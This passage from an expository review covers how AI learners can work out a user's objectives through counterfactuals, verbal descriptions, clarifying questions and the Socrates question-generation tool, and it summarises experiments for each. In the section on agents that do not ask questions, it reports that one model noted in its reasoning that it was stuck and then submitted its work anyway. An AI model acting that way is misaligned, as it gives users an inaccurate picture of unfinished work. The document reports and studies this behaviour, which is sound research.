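A small change to a real case leaves most features alone, including those the assistant has never considered, so it can reveal that a hypothesis is missing. The search for distinguishing cases lacks this advantage. The user who simply keeps Fridays free was following a rule missing from the assistant's list of three, and questions about a Tuesday and a Wednesday led the assistant to settle on "decline external". Counterfactuals built from the refused meetings would stay on a Friday. The assistant could ask whether it should have accepted the meeting if it had been at 3 p.m., if it had been short, or if it had included no outside guests. The user would say no each time, and each no would remove one of the three rules.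 With none left, the assistant would know that its list was incomplete. The method would fail if the assistant changed the day as well as the feature it meant to test.

### Many changes for one decision

A decision usually has many counterfactuals, and the user sees only the ones that somebody chose. Suppose an assistant's rule is to decline any meeting with at least six of ten warning signs, and a meeting has all ten. The assistant would accept it only if at least five signs were removed. There are 252 ways to choose five signs, all equally small changes if each sign counts the same, so a user who sees one of them learns little about the rule.

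Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, add that counterfactuals differ in what they guarantee. They identify five types and find that nearly all existing methods produce the same one, a set of new values that would change the decision in this particular case. In their example, a classifier choosing an outing on a freezing day picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading, but would pick the mountain if she liked skiing. That is a valid counterfactual, but it doesn't mean that any other hobby would have changed the plan, since a friend who likes climbing still gets the cinema.

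They also prove that no method can have three desirable properties at once: always returning a non-empty explanation, naming only values that differ from the actual case, and giving the same explanation for every case with the same outcome. So a single list of changed values can't, in general, explain every declined meeting.

The usual reply is to show several different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suggest this, and their method can produce a varied set by starting the search from different random points. Showing several works well for the assistant that acts on the three-part rule. It would accept the meeting if it were moved to 3 p.m., shortened or held without the outside guests, and any one of these changes would be enough. If the user says what she wants in each of these three cases, the assistant can work out which of the eight rules is hers.

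The reply works less well for an assistant that acts on "decline early". Only the 3 p.m. version changes its answer, and a user who sees that version alone can't tell whether length matters too. The assistant would have to add that no other single change makes a difference, or show her the changes that leave the refusal in place. An assistant that acts on "decline everything" has no counterfactuals to show. A longer list of changes also takes more of the user's attention, and whoever compiles it can leave out the ones that would alarm her.

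*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) describes a program that chooses which change to show a smart-home user. The program excludes changes the user can't control, such as the weather, and ranks the rest, favoring few changes, recent and unusual events, and limited side effects. In the paper's example, Alice is surprised to find a lamp on, and the program explains that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty.

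This is false under the rules listed in the paper. One active rule turns the lamp on after 5 p.m. and another turns it on after sunset. One of the two outranks the rule that turns the lamp off in an empty room, whether a high or a low number means high priority. The error may only be a slip in the illustration, but running the changed case through the rules would have caught it. Counterfactuals that language models write about their own answers need the same check.

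### Counterfactuals for a learned reward

A reward function returns a score rather than a decision that a small change could reverse. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) therefore compares two short stretches of behaviour that start from the same state, and shows the average reward that the learned function gives each one. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight scores +4, but it would have scored +2 if it had swerved towards the other lane. A viewer can guess that the function penalises swerving or that it penalises getting close to the other lane, and this pair is consistent with both guesses.

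Their program scores each possible pair on six criteria:

- **Validity:** the two rewards differ a lot.
- **Proximity:** the two stretches are otherwise similar.
- **Sparsity:** both are short.
- **State importance:** they start at a moment when the trained agent strongly favours some actions over others.
- **Realisticness:** the agent might plausibly have behaved in the alternative way.
- **Diversity:** the pair differs from those already shown.

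The program combines these into a weighted sum and searches for the pair with the highest total. One search method starts from each state in the original trajectory, explores a tree of possible actions, and favours the branches that lead to high-scoring pairs. A simpler method departs from the original for three actions and then lets the trained agent choose the rest.

Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues seven people and fights the fire. They learned a reward function from 1,000 expert demonstrations and generated 1,000 pairs to explain it. They tested these explanations on a neural network, not on people. The network received 46 hand-made features of each stretch, such as the average distance from an object. It trained on 800 pairs and then predicted the rewards for new ones. They measured informativeness as the correlation between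 its predictions and the learned function's rewards.

The tree search produced the most informative pairs, the simpler method did significantly worse, and random pairs did much worse than either, but no correlation exceeded 0.60. The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair and the simpler method about 5. These results show that the pairs carry usable information about one reward function in one small world. They are weak evidence about whether a person could extract it, since 800 pairs are more than anyone would study. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that people may also need different pairs than the network did. Giving more weight to sparsity did not help the network, but it might help people, who can follow only a few features at once.

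Validity had the strongest link with informativeness, but a large gap in reward is the wrong target for surfacing rival objectives. Consider the robot arm whose objective may be to keep away from the person, the laptop or the table. A path close to all three will score far below one that avoids them all, whichever objective is right. The pair has high validity, but the user's choice between them would hardly help the robot decide which objective she has. Such pairs are more useful to a person inspecting a function that the learner has already chosen.

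### How people judge counterfactuals

Researchers usually grade counterfactuals with formulas, such as the distance from the original or the number of features changed. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 online workers to imagine being refused a loan and to choose between two sets of changes that would get it approved. The workers chose the set closer to the original application about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the researchers had picked pairs where the closer set was no longer closer once they weighted distance by their own guesses about which changes are hard.

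In a follow-up, 41 people made 25 such choices, from which the researchers estimated how hard each person found each kind of change. In a second session, participants chose the option that was closer, with changes weighted by their own estimated difficulty, 80% of the time, so the smallest change depends on who has to make it. Participants also had limits. For example, one rejected any option that needed a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

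These participants were choosing what they would be willing to do, not trying to find out what a model had learned. The black law students couldn't act on a counterfactual that changed their race, but it was the most important thing they could have learned about the network. A learner that shows only changes that are easy to act on may hide the misunderstanding its user most needs to see.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven standard formulas for scoring counterfactual explanations with the judgements of 167 people. Participants rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Across all 85, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. It measures how much closer the changed case lies to training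 examples of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The correlations for the other six formulas were all below 0.1 in size.

The correlations also varied by topic. The diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Combining formulas gave no reliable improvement. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could have missed modest correlations within a topic, but it should have detected a formula good enough to replace human judges.

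People's preferences between counterfactuals and ordinary causal explanations also depend on the situation. Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in automated homes and offices, each with a causal explanation ("the speaker is on because…") and a counterfactual one. Neither type was the clear favourite. Participants rated the causal wording much clearer (4.24 against 2.94) and the content of the two about equally. They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the system was doing.

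### Seven kinds of explanation compared

The broadest of these comparisons is a Georgia Tech experiment reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022). In it, 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about short everyday stories with help from a virtual agent. The agent suggested an answer to each of 14 main questions and was wrong on five. Each participant saw one kind of explanation throughout, or none, and then filled in a 30-item survey, scored from 30 to 210, on how understandable and useful the explanations were.

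| Condition | What participants saw | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A sentence on how the story would have to change for the second-likeliest answer | 177 | 64.7 |
| Case-based | Three similar stories with their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| Templated language | A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
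| Crowd-sourced | The share of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true/false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| No explanation | The suggestion alone | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability scores | A probability for each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

In Silva and colleagues' study, counterfactuals were the only explanations that people rated significantly higher than no explanation (p = 0.012). Counterfactuals scored only slightly higher than cases and templated language, and the differences among the three were not significant. The kind of explanation also did not significantly affect trust, the number of correct answers, the time taken or how often people followed the agent's advice, so counterfactuals did not measurably help people spot the agent's mistakes.

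The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, including ones that supported the agent's wrong answers. Because no model produced the answers, the experiment couldn't test whether the explanations were faithful or how well readers could predict a model's output on changed inputs (counterfactual simulatability). Choudhury and colleagues, however, cite two experiments by Warren, Byrne and Keane, with more than 330 participants, in which people predicted better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation.

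The Georgia Tech counterfactuals were also written as sentences. Participants read a description of a changed story in one condition and the name of a feature in another, so 177 versus 170 is a comparison between two kinds of content, both expressed in words.

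## Stating the candidate objectives in words

A counterfactual written as a sentence still describes one changed meeting. The assistant can also state the rules themselves, without having to find the right meeting to show. For example, "I can't tell whether you turn down early meetings, long ones or ones with outside guests" presents all three candidate objectives at once. If the user replies "the early ones", the assistant has its answer after one question, compared with an average of 1.67 questions when it used cases.

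The gap widens as the assistant considers more rules. To tell apart all 128 rules that fit the three refusals case by case, it needs seven answers, one for each kind of meeting the user hasn't yet judged. She could give the same information in one sentence: "I decline early meetings unless they're short and internal." From that scope and exception, the assistant can work out the right response to all eight kinds, including any that have never appeared in her calendar. It no longer needs next month's invitations to include a meeting that separates the candidates.

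Her sentence may also describe a rule the assistant had not considered. An assistant limited to rules of the form "decline if all of these features are present" has no such exception on its list. The user who keeps Fridays free is a clearer example. Her truthful answers about two well-chosen meetings led the assistant to the wrong rule. If it had asked her in words whether the reason was the early start, the length or the guests, she could have said, "None of those, I keep Fridays free." Her answer would correct the assistant's list, provided the assistant lets her answer freely and can use a feature it wasn't tracking.

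### Teaching a complicated rule

The best experimental support for explaining in words comes from a teaching game by Sumers and colleagues, in which the teacher either typed messages or replayed the round while the pupil watched. In each of ten rounds, the pupil had 30 seconds to study a screen with five objects in each corner, then eight seconds to steer around the screen and collect some. Every object was worth plus or minus one point, and only the teacher could see which. At the end, the pupil had to give the value of each of the eight kinds of object.

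The first experiment, with 416 people, varied the rule's complexity, measured by how many times its shortest statement mentions a feature. "Blue is good" takes one mention, "Filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" takes four, and the hardest rules take six. Pupils did worse on complicated rules under both methods, but the drop was steeper for those who had only watched. The regression coefficients imply that messages multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules, 2.3 for the middle ones and 3.6 for the hardest.

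Pupils who learned from demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. Someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may decide that triangles are good and miss the rest of the rule. The evidence for this tendency is weak (p = 0.045), and some teachers may have simplified the rule on purpose to get their pupils a decent score. Still, this kind of mistake is a concern when an assistant shows its rule through cases. A user who sees it decline one early, long meeting may well conclude that it declines all early meetings.

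### When the teacher cannot name the features

Sumers and colleagues suspected that messages worked because teachers could name the features that mattered. Their second experiment, with 568 people, used only the simple and middle rules and hid the colours, shapes and fills from some teachers. These teachers could still see where each object was and what it was worth.

Hiding the features from teachers badly impaired teaching by message but left demonstration largely unaffected. In principle, teachers could still have passed on everything by message, and one did type out the value of every object in every round, but most sent remarks such as "first 3 positive". They sent more text than the teachers who could see the features, yet their pupils learned less from it. Even with the simplest rules, which most pupils worked out in the end, these pairs collected fewer points along the way than pairs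 that used demonstrations. Demonstrating was easier because a teacher can play well without knowing what the objects look like to the pupil, and three-quarters of the replays earned the highest possible score.

Players also rated the game's difficulty. With the middle rules, demonstrators found it easy and their pupils found it hard, which fits the idea that showing leaves the inference to the receiver. With messages, both teachers and pupils found the game easy when the teacher could see the features and hard when the teacher could not. So where the words were available, telling seems to have reduced the total work, not just moved it from one person to the other.

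The 2020 *Show or Tell?*, by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, had already found the same weakness in a similar game, with 164 pairs and object values from −10 to 10. These are the average final scores:

| Teaching method | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who could not see the colours and shapes did not help on average. People who could see the values themselves averaged 168, well above the average for any kind of teaching.

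The problem seems to lie in what the teachers wrote about. Excluding common filler words, names of colours and shapes made up 24% of the words from teachers who could see those features and 2% from teachers who could not. The second group wrote about positions and order instead ("top left corner is the best"). Such remarks help little once the next round puts different objects in that corner.

In this earlier game, messages had no real advantage over demonstrations in points, even when the teacher saw everything (100 against 98). But only pupils whose teachers could name colours and shapes gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Pupils who watched demonstrations learned that circles in general were good, which is roughly true but less exact. Messages were often incomplete at first, because many teachers described the best objects straight away and mentioned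 only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. An assistant could likewise state accurately that it declines early meetings but leave out what it does on Fridays.

### Objectives that nobody has a word for

In both games, the case for telling depends on the two sides having a word for the feature that decides the outcome and applying it to the same cases. Suppose the assistant counts any start before 10 a.m. as early, and the user means before 9. She answers "the early ones" honestly, and the assistant then declines everything between 9 and 10. Neither has reason to suspect that they mean different things by "early". Asking her about a 9:30 invitation would expose the difference at once.

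The condition fails more completely when the assistant has learned a feature that has no name. Suppose it adds up the hours before noon at which a meeting starts, twice its length in hours and the number of outside guests, and declines if the total is above 6. No ordinary word picks out these meetings. If the assistant describes its rule as "I decline early meetings", with "early" meaning before 10, the description goes wrong in both directions:

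| Meeting | Total | What the assistant does | What "I decline early meetings" suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m., one hour, no guests | 5 | Accepts | Declines |
| 9 a.m., one hour, two guests | 7 | Declines | Declines |
| 11 a.m., two hours, two guests | 7 | Declines | Accepts |

The assistant could instead state the formula, which would be exact, but few people could tell from it whether they agreed. It could also list meetings one by one, as the teachers who couldn't see the features did. The user could say immediately which of the three invitations in the table she would attend.

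This favours examples only up to a point. In the second experiment by Sumers and colleagues, demonstrations worked about as well when the teacher could not see the features, but pupils taught by demonstration had trouble with the middle rules in both conditions. An objective that is complicated and has no name is hard to convey through either examples or descriptions.

Having the words isn't always enough either. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of music, dance, cooking, martial arts and medical procedures have large specialist vocabularies but still use demonstrations. Carrying a mug with a robot arm is probably closer to these skills than to a game with pink circles. "Carry it gently" uses familiar words, but a person may still need to see the movement to know whether she would call it gentle.

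People can also invent a word when they lack one. The games prevented this because only the teacher could send messages, so the pupil could not ask what a remark meant. An assistant could show its user five meetings with a high total, suggest calling them "draining", and let her object to any that don't belong. The word would then stand for the feature. Neither game tested whether two parties can do this reliably, and establishing the word would still take a few examples. The 2020 *Show or Tell?* similarly recommends that teachers demonstrate the general behaviour first, then correct the details in words.

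### What must hold when the teacher is an AI

In these experiments, humans taught humans. To apply the results to an AI addressing a person, we have to assume several things that were built into the games.

The human teachers had to convey one rule, but an AI has to convey every candidate objective. The teachers also had up to nine chances to watch their pupil play and correct a misunderstanding before the last round, while the AI has a message or two.

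The teacher and pupil in each pair also had a common interest, since a bonus depended on the pupil's score, so the teacher had no reason to describe anything but the real rule. An AI's sentence may read well without matching what the system does, and the games give no evidence about how often that happens.

Most importantly, the pupils only had to learn the rule and had no wishes of their own to compare with it. A user who reads "I decline early meetings" has to understand the statement and then compare it with what she wants before she can notice that it is not what she meant. The games provide evidence about understanding. Research on reward descriptions and robot explanations comes closer to testing the comparison.

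### Two networks with no language to start from

The human players also already shared a language with words for pink and circle. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed that advantage by training pairs of neural networks that had to invent their own language. The teacher network knew how many points each colour and each shape was worth, and the student network had to pick the most valuable of three objects. In one condition, the teacher sent up to ten symbols from a set of 80, none of which meant anything at the start. In the other, it sent two worked examples, each with three objects and the best choice among them. The researchers trained each pair together for 128,000 games, then tested it on point schemes it had not seen before.

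Examples worked better than symbols with three colours and three shapes, but symbols worked better with more of each, up to six. Performance with symbols stayed fairly level as the task grew, while performance with examples fell. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible examples grows too fast. Three colours and three shapes give 84 possible sets of three objects to use as an example, and six of each give 7,140. The number of colours and shapes a teacher might want to comment on only doubles, from 6 to 12.

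Symbols also worked better than examples when the teacher had trained on few point schemes. When the training set covered only 5% of the possible schemes, students who received symbols still did well above chance, while students taught by examples did no better than chance. In the run that Yu and colleagues examined, though, the teacher used only two different messages. These can't specify a whole point scheme, so each must have stood for something general, like "red and blue are good".

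The advantage of language for complicated tasks therefore doesn't depend on starting with an existing language. However, both networks received the same colours and shapes as input, so they never faced the mismatch that ruined the human teachers' messages. They also developed their code over far more games than any user would play, and even a teacher with little practice knew the true point scheme for the current game.

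### Language models that notice an ambiguity and answer anyway

Language models seem well suited to this approach, provided they decide to ask. They learned their vocabulary from people, so they have words for most of the features people would name and can phrase a question about almost anything. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) gives the example of someone who enters a room full of jackets and asks, "What size is that jacket?" A person would ask which one, but language models tend to pick a jacket and answer.

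Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models fail to notice such ambiguities or notice them and answer anyway. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of which had more than one reading, such as "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on the film. In one test, ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, the same models just had to answer it. GPT-4.1 identified 75.5% of the ambiguous questions in the first test but asked for clarification on 0.3% of them in the second. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%, and its rate fell to 2.4% when the researchers added relevant Wikipedia passages.

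The title overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity. GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, so its judgement was only somewhat better than chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4% of the unambiguous questions, slightly more often than on the ambiguous ones, so its requests were not a sign of real ambiguity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, asking about 2.3% of the ambiguous questions and 0.2% of the unambiguous ones. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful. They also found that models cited scope as the source of ambiguity less often than people did. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent or a single battle. This gap is worrying for a system that has to state the scope of a rule.

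These ten models are old, but newer ones have the same habit when they work as agents. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each of simulated office work with details missing, plus a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, once with the full task and once with part of it garbled. The agent could have recovered the full text by asking a relevant question. In 62 pairs of runs, it succeeded with the full task and failed with the garbled one, and in 59 of those failures it never asked anything. In some of these, it put an object in the wrong box because the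 sorting rule was missing.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured the cost of not asking. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing piece only if the question was about it. For the database tasks, the results were as follows, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded:

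| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Missing pieces it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

The test is deliberately strict, and an agent that misses even one gap fails. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, would find all of four gaps in only 14% of attempts. Still, the models' behaviour suggests that they could have done better. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway, a pattern that accounted for 45% of the failures classed as alignment failures. A 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions and solved more tasks after Trinh and colleagues trained it with a reward of 0.3 for each question that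 addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a bonus for covering more of the gaps. Training only on database tasks also improved the model's questions about software, and vice versa.

Claude usually noticed the gaps only while working on the task. It asked about 61% of them when it could look at the database, but only about 11% when it had just the task description. An assistant that tries to state all its uncertainties before it starts would therefore miss most of them.

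### Whether a question is worth asking

Each question also takes the user's time. *When to Ask, When to Answer* argues that a model should ask only when the answer would change what it does. Suppose the scheduling assistant, with its three equally likely rules, receives an invitation to a short internal meeting at 9 a.m. If it accepts without asking, it has a one in three chance of being wrong, so a question is worth asking if a third of the harm from a mistake exceeds the harm from interrupting her. When all three rules give the same answer, asking has no benefit.

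Making models ask more often doesn't guarantee better results. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, carried out 74 tasks on websites for simulated users who phrased the requests in their own words. Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked were about a requirement the user had left out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average completion score on these users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421.

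Missing information was the smaller problem in those tasks. Among the runs that scored lower than the same task with its original wording, 17% lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned, while in 60% the agent acted on something the user had said and still got it wrong. When GPT-6 Astra already had complete instructions for a task such as sending an email, forcing it to ask a question lowered its score from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user replied with extra constraints that the scoring didn't cover. Li and colleagues treat this as a loss, though following a real user's extra wishes would serve her well.

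### From an answer to a formal specification

A user's answer is useful only if the learner turns it into the right rule. Formal specifications test this step strictly because a computer can check the result. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) used 189 tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs. For each task, a model had to state which inputs a program may receive (the precondition) and what must be true of its output (the postcondition). In the baseline, the model worked from a short description. In the other conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first asked a simulated developer up to three or up to ten questions, then wrote a fuller description for the model to translate.

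| Model that wrote the specification | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

The changes in correct specifications range from a gain of 6.3 points to a loss of 4.2, and none is statistically significant at the usual threshold. GPT-5.6 comes closest (p = 0.065 with three questions). Raising the limit from three questions to ten increased the number asked from between two and three to about seven, but did not improve the total for any of the four models. The test conditions were also favorable, since the simulated developer had the reference solution and answered more precisely than most people could.

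The losses came mainly from translation into Lean. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the specifications itself, three questions helped it with some preconditions, but 13 fewer of its postconditions passed the check for ruling out wrong outputs. The number of specifications that were valid Lean also fell, from 162 to 147. Among the valid ones, the correct share rose from 70% to 74%, which suggests that the answers carried useful information that the model failed to write down properly. Allaham and colleagues warn against reading much into that comparison, because the valid specifications in the two conditions cover different tasks.

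How the system arrives at its question seems to matter more than how many it asks. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, worked with signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements such as "the engine speed must fall below 2,700 rpm within four seconds". When their system detects an ambiguous requirement, it does almost exactly what the case for telling recommends:

1. It translates the requirement into a formula several times, with some randomness, to get a set of candidates.
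2. It translates each candidate back into ordinary language.
3. It compares these descriptions with one another and with the original requirement.
4. It asks the user about the point on which they differ.

When the system used GPT-4o and compared verbal descriptions of the candidates, experts judged that 94.6% of its questions identified the real ambiguity. This fell to 67.1% when it compared the formulas directly, and to 45.6% when a prompt just told the model to find the ambiguity and ask about it. Three candidates were enough, and adding many more made the questions slightly worse. Putting the candidates into words therefore helped the system find how they differed, even before any user had read the descriptions.

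Ten people with experience of the notation then answered the system's questions. The finished formulas matched the reference formulas on 67.1% of their symbols in one set of requirements and 70.7% in another, compared with 52.8% and 57.2% for the best earlier method. Part of that gain comes from models that Fang and colleagues trained for the task. When five ordinary models asked clarifying questions without the help of those trained models, accuracy rose for all five on the first set and fell for all five on the second, although the paper draws the general conclusion that interactive methods do better.

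The paper's own worked example shows how an answer can get lost. The requirement says that between 10 and 150 seconds, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks when those 30 seconds begin, and the user says they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The verbal description then includes this correctly. The final formula is

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5),

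where F means "at some time in this interval" and G means "throughout this interval". Under the paper's definitions, both intervals count from the moment at which the formula applies, here the start of the recording. The formula therefore requires x₂ to be low during the first 30 seconds, whenever x₁ crosses its threshold. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the user expects something to happen to x₂ from 100 to 130 seconds, and the formula places no requirement on x₂ in that period. She approved a correct sentence and got a different rule. Running the formula on that one recording would have revealed the mistake.

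## Describing a situation in words and letting the person choose the outcome

A single test recording would have exposed the wrong formula by showing how the rule behaves. But a person shown only a test case may not see why the learner is asking about it. A learner can combine examples with verbal descriptions by describing a situation in words, listing the different outcomes its candidate rules predict, and letting the person choose one.

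The scheduling assistant could write: "Imagine three invitations. The first is for a short, internal meeting early in the day. The second is for a long, internal meeting in the afternoon. The third is for a short afternoon meeting with outside guests. Which should I decline?" The assistant would decline a different invitation under each of its three rules, so one answer identifies the rule, whereas asking about one invitation at a time may take two questions. Asking about three real invitations at once would save the same question, but invitations described in words don't have to exist.

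Barnaby and colleagues developed this idea in Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions to find out which of many candidate programs a user wants.

### The question about Alice's photo

Alice, who wants to blur every face but her own, is also the only blonde, the only person smiling and the person furthest left in the one picture she edits. Socrates asks her to imagine another photo with three people in it:

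- Alice is blonde and smiling, but not furthest left.
- Person X is smiling and furthest left, but not blonde.
- Person Y is blonde, but neither smiling nor furthest left.

It then asks which people should stay unblurred. Four of the candidate programs give four different answers:

| Candidate program | Who stays unblurred | Option |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone but Alice | Alice | (a) Only Alice |
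| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and X | (b) Alice and Person X |
| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Y | (c) Alice and Person Y |
| Blur everyone but the person furthest left | X | (d) None of the above |

If Alice chooses (a), only the first of these four fits her answer. A program that spares anyone who is both blonde and smiling would also fit, so Socrates needs another question to rule it out. It needed 4.1 questions on average on the paper's photo-editing tasks.

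Option (d) is the answer that the "furthest left" program gives, but a user could also read it as a way to report that the list is incomplete. If what she wants is missing from the list, she might choose (d), and Socrates would then keep that program as if she had picked it.

### What makes a question valid

Barnaby and colleagues write a question as

Q = (φ, ψ₁, …, ψₖ).

The precondition φ describes a class of inputs, such as photos containing three people like these. Each postcondition ψᵢ describes a possible property of the output, such as "only Alice is unblurred", and becomes one of the options. The notation {φ} P {ψᵢ}, called a Hoare triple, means that whenever the input satisfies φ, the output of program P satisfies ψᵢ.

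A question is valid if it meets two conditions for the list of candidates H:

- **Mutual exclusion:** no program in H satisfies {φ} P {ψᵢ} for two different options.
- **Coverage:** every program in H satisfies it for at least one option.

Each candidate rule should fall under exactly one option, so that each answer has a definite consequence. Suppose the assistant asks, "If a meeting is early, should I accept or decline?" The rule "decline long meetings" fits neither option, because it declines some early meetings and accepts others, so the question doesn't cover every candidate. Asking about an early meeting that is short and internal fixes this, because each of the three rules then gives one definite answer.

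A question's disambiguation power is again the share of candidates that its least helpful answer eliminates. If the four programs in the table are the only candidates, each option matches one program, so any answer eliminates the other three and Alice's question scores 3/4.

Coverage doesn't measure wishes that are missing from the list, such as that of the user who simply keeps Fridays free. If the assistant asks her about "a short internal meeting at 9 a.m.", the right answer is that it depends on the day. If it showed her a real invitation for a Tuesday, she would just accept it and not notice the problem. The description leaves the day open, which gives her a chance to notice, though she may picture an ordinary Tuesday without realising it. To report the problem, she would also need an option such as "it depends", which none of the paper's sample questions offers.

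### How Socrates builds a question

Each round has six steps:

1. Take a random sample of the remaining programs. For each pair, work out from the code which conditions guarantee that their outputs differ.
2. Combine some of these conditions into a single precondition φ that separates many pairs but is still simple.
3. Work out what each program does under φ, and group the programs that do the same thing.
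4. Merge the groups into at most four options of roughly equal size.
5. For each option, find the shortest postcondition that holds for its programs and for none of the others.
6. Have a language model, GPT-4o, put the question into English. Discard every program that conflicts with the user's answer.

The rounds continue until all remaining programs behave identically.

In step 2, Socrates maximises the number of pairs of programs that the precondition φ separates, minus a penalty for each condition in φ. In one of the paper's examples, one program brightens brown-haired faces, another brightens smiling faces, and a third brightens faces above guitars. Two preconditions each separate two of the three pairs. The first uses four conditions to describe a brown-haired face that isn't smiling, next to something that isn't a guitar. The second uses five to describe a smiling blonde face above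 a guitar. Socrates chooses the first because it has fewer conditions.

Step 4 involves a choice between listing more options and asking more questions. Suppose the scheduling assistant considers a rule for each of the eight combinations of three features, and asks about three meetings that each lack a different feature. The eight rules then give eight different answers, which is too many to list. The assistant could instead offer four options that cover the first two meetings and leave the third open. Any answer would leave two possible rules, and a second question would decide between them.

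Socrates chooses the situation first and the options second, because searching for the best combination of both would take too long. As a result, it can miss a better question. When Barnaby and colleagues replaced the search in step 2 with any condition that separated two programs, Socrates needed about twice as many questions. Replacing the balanced groups with random ones raised the number of questions by 84%.

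They also prove that Socrates finds the intended program if it is on a finite list and the user always answers correctly. The intended program always agrees with a correct answer, so Socrates never discards it. Barnaby and colleagues assume that each question divides the remaining programs between at least two answers, so every answer removes at least one program. The list shrinks until only programs equivalent to the intended one are left. In practice, Socrates analyses loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so Barnaby and colleagues checked the final programs by hand.

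### Perfect answers on 157 tasks

They compared Socrates with three older methods that ask the user for the correct output on a chosen input. SampleSy chooses the input by worst-case elimination and LearnSy by expected information gain. SmartLabel extends SampleSy to photos, where the software that recognises faces and objects can be wrong. A simulated user answered every question correctly. The table shows how often each method found a program that behaves like the intended one on every possible input, averaged over five runs.

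| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Socrates | Older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring tables | 80 | 100% | SampleSy 80.3%, LearnSy 78.5% |
| Restructuring nested data files | 15 | 100% | SampleSy 62.7%, LearnSy 64.0% |
| Editing photos | 37 | 100% | SmartLabel 84.9% |
| Searching photos | 25 | 100% | SmartLabel 86.4% |

The older methods failed mainly because their questions could cover only a fixed pool of inputs, which averaged between 75 and 375 inputs depending on the kind of task. When the remaining programs gave the same output for every input in the pool, the method returned one of them at random, and some of those programs gave wrong outputs for other inputs. The researchers generated the pools for tables and data files themselves, making them as large as they could while keeping every method's waiting time under ten seconds. Larger or better-chosen pools might have narrowed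 the gap.

None of this shows that verbal descriptions work better than concrete inputs. If a question meets the two validity conditions, any single input that satisfies φ divides the candidates the same way the description does. A perfect answerer would therefore rule out the same candidates whether shown the input or the description. Socrates succeeds because it reasons about all possible inputs when it chooses the question.

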